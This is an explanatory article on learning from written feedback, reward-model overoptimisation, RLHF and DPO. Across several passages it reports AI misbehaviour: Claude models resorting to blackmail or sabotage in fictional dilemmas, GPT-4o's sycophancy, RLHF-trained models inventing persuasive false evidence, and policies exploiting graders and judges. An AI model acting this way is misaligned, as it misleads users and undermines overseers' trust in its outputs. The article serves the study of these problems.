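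Morris and colleagues suggest that a score provides a sparse but clean signal. Features of an answer that matter to the score vary with it, and the rest cancel out over repeated samples. An example answer doesn't show which of its features matter, so in supervised training the model has to learn the answer's incidental wording along with its method.

Their 15-point gain may come partly from learning to present answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning, since they also quote another study's evaluation in which the same model scored 88% before any training. On six benchmarks, most of them harder, training only 196 numbers still captured 87% of the improvement that came from training the whole network. That is too few numbers to hold much new mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the model, and the scores made the model use it more reliably. Researchers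 have also suspected that the pretraining data for Qwen models included similar problems, which would make these models unusually easy to improve this way.

### No record of the lesson

An update changes the policy's weights but leaves it no copy of the answer, the score or the alternatives to consult later. The policy starts from the next prompt alone. Unlike a student, who can reread a marked essay and decide that the teacher was wrong, the policy can't reconsider a score, so a mistaken score changes the weights just as effectively as a correct one. Whether training can produce a model that tries to score well is a separate question.

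Karpathy compares what a model holds in its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text it is currently reading to working memory. Patel roughly calculated that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of its pretraining text, but uses about 320 kilobytes of memory for each token it is currently reading. Storage space isn't the same as useful knowledge, but the difference helps explain why models can often make good use of a comment they are given to read, even though training on scores conveys so little.

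### Putting the comments back

Several groups have used this ability to include written comments in training. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges the methods by how much they compress the feedback, from keeping a full critique to reducing it to one number. Feedback from an AI judge can be compressed too. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score, and that training typically discards the reasoning. A judge might work through a detailed rubric, for example, while the policy receives only the total score.

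In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), Song, Chen and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt a task, gave it a critique from a much larger Qwen model, and let it try again. Users want a good answer the first time, without a critic, so the team tested two ways to carry the improvement over to first attempts. One trains the model to produce its revised answer from the original prompt alone. The other trains it to predict the critique. The table compares both methods with ordinary GRPO, which uses only scores. All results are for first attempts without a critique.

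| Task | Before training | Scores only | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large for the puzzles and small for mathematics. The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the improvement may come from skills transferred from the larger model. But the content of the critiques also mattered, because the model trained on revisions did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence that only called the previous answer correct or incorrect.

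They also found that giving the model critiques isn't enough. When they rewarded both attempts in the usual way, the model got better at revising, but its first attempts at the puzzles were right 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than with scores alone. Teachers may have seen something similar in students who fix every marked error and then make the same errors in the next essay.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, dealt with credit assignment more directly. Their model writes an answer, receives feedback such as an error message, and then goes back over its own answer with the feedback in view. It doesn't write anything new at this point. The algorithm only checks how the feedback changes the probability of each token already in the answer:

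advantage of a token = log [probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it]

In one example, the model writes a short program to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rescores its program with that comment in context, it gives a lower probability to the part that extends the list to n, while the probabilities of nearly all the other tokens hardly change. If a token's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 (invented figures), its advantage would be −2.2, and a token whose probability stayed the same would get zero. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the feedback towards those it gave with the feedback. The same network is both teacher and student, in the distillation sense of those words.

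On recent programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. To find out where the gain came from, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into one number per answer. Accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's, so the richer feedback and the per-token credit both contributed.

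In separate tests on science questions and tool use, the model's answers were also less than a third as long on average. One GRPO-trained model's answer to a chemistry question contained "Wait" 25 times, repeated a calculation four times and was wrong. Its counterpart's answer was correct and about a seventh as long. This example is hand-picked, but it is what one would expect from Karpathy's complaint when every token in a successful attempt gets equal credit.

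The method relies on the model understanding the feedback. It did worse than GRPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its advantage grew with model size. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that earlier methods of this kind don't guarantee improvement at every step, even when the version of the model with the feedback is better. Critiques can also be wrong, and according to the survey, a model trained to follow them may learn to follow the wrong ones.

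Written feedback has nevertheless spread beyond small experiments. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) combined critiques with scores and beat methods that used scores alone across eight reasoning tasks, and *More Than a Score* (2026) applied written feedback to recommendation systems. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes using written feedback to train a commercial programming model. A single error, such as trying to use a tool that doesn't exist, barely affects the final score when hundreds of other steps succeed. Cursor's engineers therefore insert a short hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and train the model towards the probabilities it gives when it can see the hint. Cursor doesn't separately report how much the hints helped.

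Developers can also put reasons into the examples that a model imitates. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, and how to train them not to. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and its reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much data of the original kind.

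The answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways, so the reasons may not explain the whole effect. Most of these experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so they are closer to a textbook's worked problems with commentary than to comments on a student's own essay. Even so, 10,000 examples of the right choice had little effect until the examples included the reasons for it.

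## What happens to a grader when a model is trained against it?

A grader is anything that automatically scores a model's answers during training, such as a reward model, a test suite or an AI judge. It can be fairly accurate on ordinary answers but badly wrong about the answers that score highest. An answer may score well because it is good or because the grader overrates it, and training makes both kinds of answer more likely. This general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

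### Choosing the best of sixteen

The gap between score and quality can appear without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Given two random answers, this grader scores the better one higher 75% of the time.

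With 16 answers, the winner's score averages about 2.5, because the largest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77 and the score, which adds two such values, spreads √2 times as widely. Quality and error contribute equally to that spread, so each supplies about 1.25 of the winning score on average. The winner's error is higher than the average of zero across all 16 answers because an answer that the grader underrates rarely wins.

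Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. When quality and error both average zero, it is:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error had half the standard deviation of quality, 80% of the winning score would reflect quality. Under this rule, quality always rises with the score, so an engineer who trusted the score would overestimate the improvement but still be right to pick the top answer.

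### A few enormous errors

Now the same grader has a rare fault. It gives one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality, a bonus large enough to decide the contest, and the bonuses vary widely in size. The table shows the average quality of the winner.

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary errors only | With the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
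| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A benchmark of 300 answers would miss the fault about three times in four, but a search through 10,000 answers almost always finds it. When it does, the highest-scoring answer is no better than one picked at random.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve (formally, if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential). When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from one extreme error and owes little to quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if such errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average quality back to where it started. If the errors are independent of quality but light-tailed, average quality keeps rising.

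Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models. The larger one's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing dramatic. This is only partly reassuring, because they measured the scores rather than the errors in them. The good outcome also depends on the errors being independent of quality, which the researchers doubt. Reward models that overrate jargon or confidence do so systematically, and systematic errors can make quality fall even without heavy tails.

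### Measuring the rise and fall

To see whether quality falls, researchers need to know the true reward of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the same answers with the gold model.

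The proxy's score went on rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, a pattern that they named overoptimisation.

They used KL divergence to measure how far optimization had moved the policy from the reference model it started as. KL divergence is the average, over the answers the policy now writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the reference model gave a particular answer once in 55 tries and the policy now always gives it, the KL divergence is about 4 nats. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for the best of 16.

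With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a true reward of 0.75 at a KL of 1. The reward peaks at 1 when the KL reaches 4, falls back to 0.75 at 9, and is zero at 16, no better than before any selection. A KL of 4 corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 150 answers, and a KL of 16 to choosing the best of about 24 million, so best-of-n sampling would seldom go that far in practice.

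With the same two numbers, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at a KL of about 400. The real coefficients differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for both the improvement and the decline. KL values therefore aren't directly comparable between methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of selecting from up to 60,000.

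Larger proxies had a lower β, and more comparisons generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the training, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. There was therefore no sign that the larger policy was better at exploiting the proxy's weaknesses, as one would expect a shrewder student to be with a marker's. This comparison covered only two policy sizes, in 2022, so it can't establish whether the same is true of today's models.

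Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy would learn to reward length, and the policy's answers would keep getting longer after length had stopped helping.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score. The highest-scoring of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, above the sponge's.

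Most people would presumably still prefer the sponge. One riddle proves little, but the gold model is only another reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the difference between what labels record and what people want. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of language models, so they may share errors that the experiment couldn't detect. For both reasons, training on real preferences could go wrong sooner than these curves suggest.

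### Without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

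As the policies drifted further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Runs allowed to drift further often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model was less prone to this decline under one of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a parabola in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for any exact formula.

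Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little a set of comparisons determines. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, with annotators preferring A to B once, B to A once, and never comparing C with either. A policy that gives A and B half the time each minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives C, because the loss depends only on how A and B compare. In practice, almost all possible answers are, like C, never compared with anything.

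### How much do more comparisons help?

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable improvement depends on the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence that engineers allow, the gain in true reward grows roughly as:

√min(ln M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about how good any other answer is. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, even if every answer were relevant to the prompt, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

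Engineers should therefore let a policy drift further when they have more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They waste information if they allow less drift than this, and risk selecting for the grader's mistakes if they allow more.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, choosing from as many as 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either. √ln M fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth proportional to √M fitted much worse, at 80.3%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed collection without training a policy or using human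 preferences.

### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear even when it was inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

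OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

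OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Managers weighed the good results against the testers' vague unease and decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear enough for engineers to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

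The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new training had pushed the model to improve. Better ratings could mean better answers or more flattery, and there was no way to tell which from the ratings alone. The testers' unease was valuable because the model had not been trained on their judgements.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company thinks each change may have contributed. The episode is not a clean example of the curves above, because OpenAI changed the mixture of graders as well as training the model against it. The grader may also have reflected users' approval accurately, since people did press thumbs-up. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy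 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which suggests that the approval was real but a poor guide to what served users over time.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a separate trial in which cause and effect are easier to see, because it deliberately varied the weight on user approval. Its reward model predicted whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction. Giving that prediction a moderate weight raised the rate of "Love" reactions by 9.7% in live use, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%. With the heavy weight, the model also began to end conversations unnecessarily, presumably because users often respond to a friendly goodbye with a "Love" reaction.

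### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Flattery is fairly easy to spot if someone looks for it. It would be more worrying if training made a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this with human evaluators on two kinds of task.

For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run tests of their own. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

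Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the model was right. The table shows how often the evaluators approved a wrong answer, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Grader used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
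| Programming | The two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model's wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although training had never used those tests. One of them passed only 27% of the full test suite. The program it had written for the same task before training passed 58%, but looked worse because it failed the evaluator's first test.

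Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after roughly 500, which left the policy too little text to determine the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passage, so the policy was trained against a grader that couldn't check its answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

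They then gave both networks the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the newer model and its reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

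*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, quotes the original team as replying that many companies truncate text in training, and that hiding the passage imitates busy people who can't check a long source.

The critics seem right that the original experiment doesn't represent well-run RLHF, and the size of its effect shouldn't be taken as typical. But it still shows that when graders can't check an answer, training improves whatever they can judge, such as fluency and apparent evidence. The resulting answers also misled people who had the passage in front of them. Graders who can't check answers may become more common as models take on work that nobody has time to verify.

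More recent experiments have found similar effects with AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), small models were trained on school mathematics while larger ones judged their answers. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. One accepted solution gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. Training on the known answers raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by about five points, but training on the judge's verdicts did not improve it.

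A stricter judge can teach a model to withhold answers it knows. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that training with AI judges at their default threshold taught a model 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions, because the judges rewarded those answers. A much stricter threshold reduced the number to about one, but the model then withheld answers it knew on 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions.

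Audiences that are harder to persuade can also encourage worse behaviour. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes rewarding models for how persuasively they argued for a conviction in games based on cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. After 100 training steps, the models used more false information and misrepresentation, and the increase was largest when the listener was harder to persuade.

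### Isn't this just teaching to the test?

The classroom analogy captures much of this. An exam samples a subject, and a class that prepares only for the exam can get better marks without understanding the subject any better. The analogy also includes the hump, because working through past papers teaches real skills at first and does harm later, when practice turns into memorising the examiner's habits. Goodhart's law comes from the study of human institutions. Gao and colleagues trace its modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin on accountability, and many of its ideas to earlier work by Donald Campbell and by Goodhart.

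The classroom analogy gives a poor sense of scale, however. A student might take a dozen practice exams. Gao and colleagues used a grader to choose among as many as 60,000 answers to one question, and a training run can include hundreds of thousands of scored attempts. A marking fault that affects one essay in 1,000 would rarely matter in a school, but the earlier table shows that it can decide nearly every result when there are 10,000 answers to choose from.

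Schools also replace their exams. Examiners write new papers each year, and a marker who sees thirty suspiciously similar essays can ask what is going on. In basic RLHF the reward model stays the same while the policy changes, so any weakness remains available for the whole run. Engineers can copy the schools by refitting the reward model to fresh comparisons partway through, and Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own formula. If k successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the true reward becomes:

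R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, the formula gives 4.2 for one reward model and 7.7 for four. The paper does not test this, and the formula assumes each new reward model is as good as the last. Fresh comparisons also do not reduce the steady share of the score that comes from random error, as in the best-of-16 example.

Engineers have to find a grader's fault before they can replace it. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the cause was a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes through later training. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, mentioned goblins too. *Where the goblins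 came from*, by OpenAI, explains that the company removed the signal, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

The largest difference is intent. When a school teaches to the test, somebody knows what the exam rewards and decides to concentrate on it. Best-of-n sampling involves no such decision and no learning. The same model, with the same weights, wrote both the tornado answer and "A sponge", and the grader had more answers to choose from. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but the update needs only a score, so a model can drift towards goblins or padded answers without any representation of a grader.

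In a 2024 comment that Willison (2024) reproduces, Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said that RLHF can't run for long because the model learns to "game" it. The warning is sound, but "game" suggests a plan. Even the persuasive arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment didn't require one, because a model that has never seen the relevant part of a passage can't be hiding the right answer. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The detector may not transfer between models, so its failure is weak evidence that the model wasn't hiding anything.

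A model could also manipulate its grader on purpose. Gao and colleagues considered this in 2022 but left it out of their analysis because the models of the time were too weak to do it. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

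## What keeps the trained model close to the one it started from?

RLHF normally lowers the policy's score for answers that the reference model would have been much less likely to produce. Few schools would take marks off a student whose essays look nothing like last year's, since the student has usually learned something. Lambert says that most RLHF systems still used a penalty based on the reference model in 2026, although some prominent recipes for other kinds of reinforcement learning have dropped it.

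### The price of drifting

With the penalty included, training looks for the policy π that maximises:

expected score − β × KL(π ‖ reference)

β is the number of points deducted from the score for each nat of drift from the reference model. The algorithm estimates this penalty from the answers it samples. For each answer, it divides the policy's probability of writing it by the reference model's, takes the logarithm, multiplies by β and subtracts the result from the score. An answer that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model therefore gets a small bonus.

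This objective has an exact solution:

π*(answer) = reference(answer) × exp(score / β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score / β), and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It also lets us rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other policy does better than π*.

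Take again the three answers about the sky: vague A, passable B and good C.

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

For β = 1, the products are 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.2 × e⁴ = 10.92. They add up to 14.50, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table. The average score rises from 1.9 to 3.4, and the policy drifts 0.74 nats. With β = 4, the average score rises only to 2.3, and the policy drifts only 0.05 nats.

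With β = 1, a model that always wrote C would earn the full 4 points but drift 1.61 nats from the starting model, leaving 2.39 after the penalty. The mixture in the table scores 2.67. In that mixture, C is 3.8 times as likely as it was at the start, so the penalty takes 1.33 from its 4 points. A is about a fifth as likely as it was, which adds 1.67 to its 1 point. All three answers, including B, now score 2.67, and because none scores above the average, training stops changing their probabilities.

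The first team to apply RLHF to language models used software to choose β, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10*. They set a target for the policy's drift, and a controller raised β by up to 2% at a step when the drift was above the target and lowered it when the drift was below. Later teams mostly went back to a small fixed value.

### One answer that fools the grader

We can add a fourth answer that is nonsense. The reference model would write it once in a million tries, but the grader wrongly scores it at 20. With β = 1, the best policy writes the nonsense 97% of the time and C about 2% of the time. With β = 4, it writes the nonsense about once in 11,000 tries, and the other three answers keep their probabilities from the table.

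Whether the trained model settles on a high-scoring nonsense answer depends on β, which multiplies the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Always writing an answer that the starting model gives one time in a million means drifting 13.8 nats. At β = 1 the penalty is 13.8 points, less than the answer's score of 20, but at β = 4 it is 55 points. The probability of the nonsense answer falls abruptly between these two settings, and is already below 1% at β = 2.

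The closest classroom analogy is probably a teacher's suspicion when a weak student hands in a brilliant essay that sounds like somebody else wrote it. The teacher can talk to the student and find out. The penalty includes no such check, so β = 4 would suppress the one-in-a-million answer just as strongly if it were brilliant and deserved its 20 points.

### Reweighting what the model could already say

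The solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability under that model stays at zero whatever its score. Language models give nearly every text some probability, so in practice a rare answer can still become likely if its score is high enough. To become as likely as an answer that the reference model writes 1,000 times as often, it must score 6.9 points higher if β = 1 and 27.6 points higher if β = 4. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, from June 2026, says this kind of training "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it by the reward".

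This fits what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, which holds that the pretrained model determines most of what the finished model can do and that later training draws it out. The RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, gives the example of OLMoE, a small open model. Its developers raised its average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by redoing only the later stages of training and leaving most of the pretraining alone.

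Lambert rejects the stronger claim that these later stages teach only format and style. Base models trained by reinforcement learning on some maths problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and then also do better on other reasoning tests. Reweighting is also more powerful than it sounds, because a language model gives some tiny probability to a great many texts, most of which nobody has ever written, including new proofs and jokes.

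### Training as Bayesian updating

The same formula can also be read as a Bayesian update, in which a person multiplies a prior by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to get a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the match is exact. The reference model is the prior, exp(score / β) is the strength of the evidence, and the best policy under the penalised objective is the posterior.

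In the example, the reference model's odds of writing C rather than A are 0.4 to 1. C scores 3 points more than A, so with β = 1 the update multiplies those odds by e³, or about 20, giving 8 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that an annotator would prefer C to A are also about 20 to 1, so at β = 1 the annotators' predicted preference gets full weight as evidence. A larger β reduces that weight. With β = 4 the multiplier is only 2.1, and A stays slightly more likely than C. At the other extreme, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares training without a penalty to an update that treats the observation as absolute truth.

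Korbak and colleagues used this to explain why the penalty exists. If training maximised the score alone, the ideal policy would write the highest-scoring answer every time. A better grader wouldn't help, because people want to read more than one poem about the sea, even if one is the best. They added that maximising reward without staying close to a starting distribution damages a model's text, while methods that aim at a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They concluded that RLHF works because it keeps the model close to its starting distribution, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it.

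The algebra is correct, but it treats the grader's mistakes as evidence too. The policy that writes nonsense 97% of the time is an exact Bayesian update on faulty scores. Real training also stops well short of the exact posterior, and the theory is less useful for understanding how the policy changes along the way. Korbak and colleagues say that it doesn't yet explain why the average score tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little guidance on settings such as β.

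The reading is useful in practice because it separates what distribution developers want from how to reach it. For example, a team that wants a model never to swear can define the target as the reference model with the probability of every answer containing a curse set to zero and all other answers kept in their old proportions. Defining the target this way requires no score and gives the team no reason to change the rest of the model's behaviour.

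### Dismissing the teaching assistant

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from running the solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy:

score(answer) = β ln [π*(answer) / reference(answer)] + β ln Z

Suppose someone has lost the reward model but kept the reference model and the policy from the β = 1 column. C's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.75, a log ratio of 1.33. A's has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09, a log ratio of −1.67. The difference between the log ratios is 3, which equals the difference between their scores of 4 and 1. The individual scores can't be recovered without Z, but Bradley–Terry uses only the differences between scores, and Z cancels when one log ratio is subtracted from the other.

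Engineers can therefore put the policy itself where the reward model used to be in the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − β ln [π(rejected) / reference(rejected)])

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts the policy's weights until it has moved towards the chosen answers and away from the rejected ones by about the right amount. In the basic method, engineers sample no new answers during training.

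Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. In the classroom analogy, the student learns directly from the teacher's choices, with no teaching assistant. This is odd for anyone who learned RLHF as a story about that assistant, because DPO removes the assistant but still needs the student's earlier self. That earlier self is a frozen copy of the starting model, and its probabilities are the denominators of the ratios in DPO's loss.

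The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, which no teacher would call progress. Suppose β is 1 and the policy's probability of the chosen answer falls from 0.2 to 0.1, while that of the rejected answer falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18, although the policy now gives the chosen answer half as often and the lost probability has moved to answers that nobody compared. Lambert describes a common fix, adding a second term to the loss that keeps the chosen answer likely in absolute terms. Overoptimisation still happens without a reward model, as it did with DPO, whose win rates rose and then fell.

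### Why variety shrinks

The table already shows some loss of variety, since one answer gets three quarters of the probability at β = 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, traced this to the objective itself. An answer's probability rises exponentially with its score, and β sets how steeply. At β = 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a score advantage of just 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, so one answer gets nearly all the probability.

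A program that checks maths answers gives every correct answer the same reward, so the optimal trained model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for those answers. If the reference model writes one correct proof 100 times as often as another, the optimal model will too, at any value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but rare answers. The rarer proof would need a bonus of β ln 100, or about 4.6β, to become as common as the other. They report more variety with no loss of quality in tests on language models and on models that design molecules.

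Removing wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. If training did only that and kept the correct answers in proportion, a model given many tries at a problem should succeed at least as often as before. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls it a central paradox of the field that trained models often become more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many.

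*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reason. There may be no setting of the network's weights that produces the ideal mixture, in which case training selects among imperfect policies. When β is small, that selection depends almost entirely on accuracy. At β = 0.001, one extra percentage point of correct answers offsets 10 nats of drift, which is the drift from always giving an answer that the reference model wrote once in 22,000 tries. A narrow policy that is right slightly more often therefore beats a varied one.

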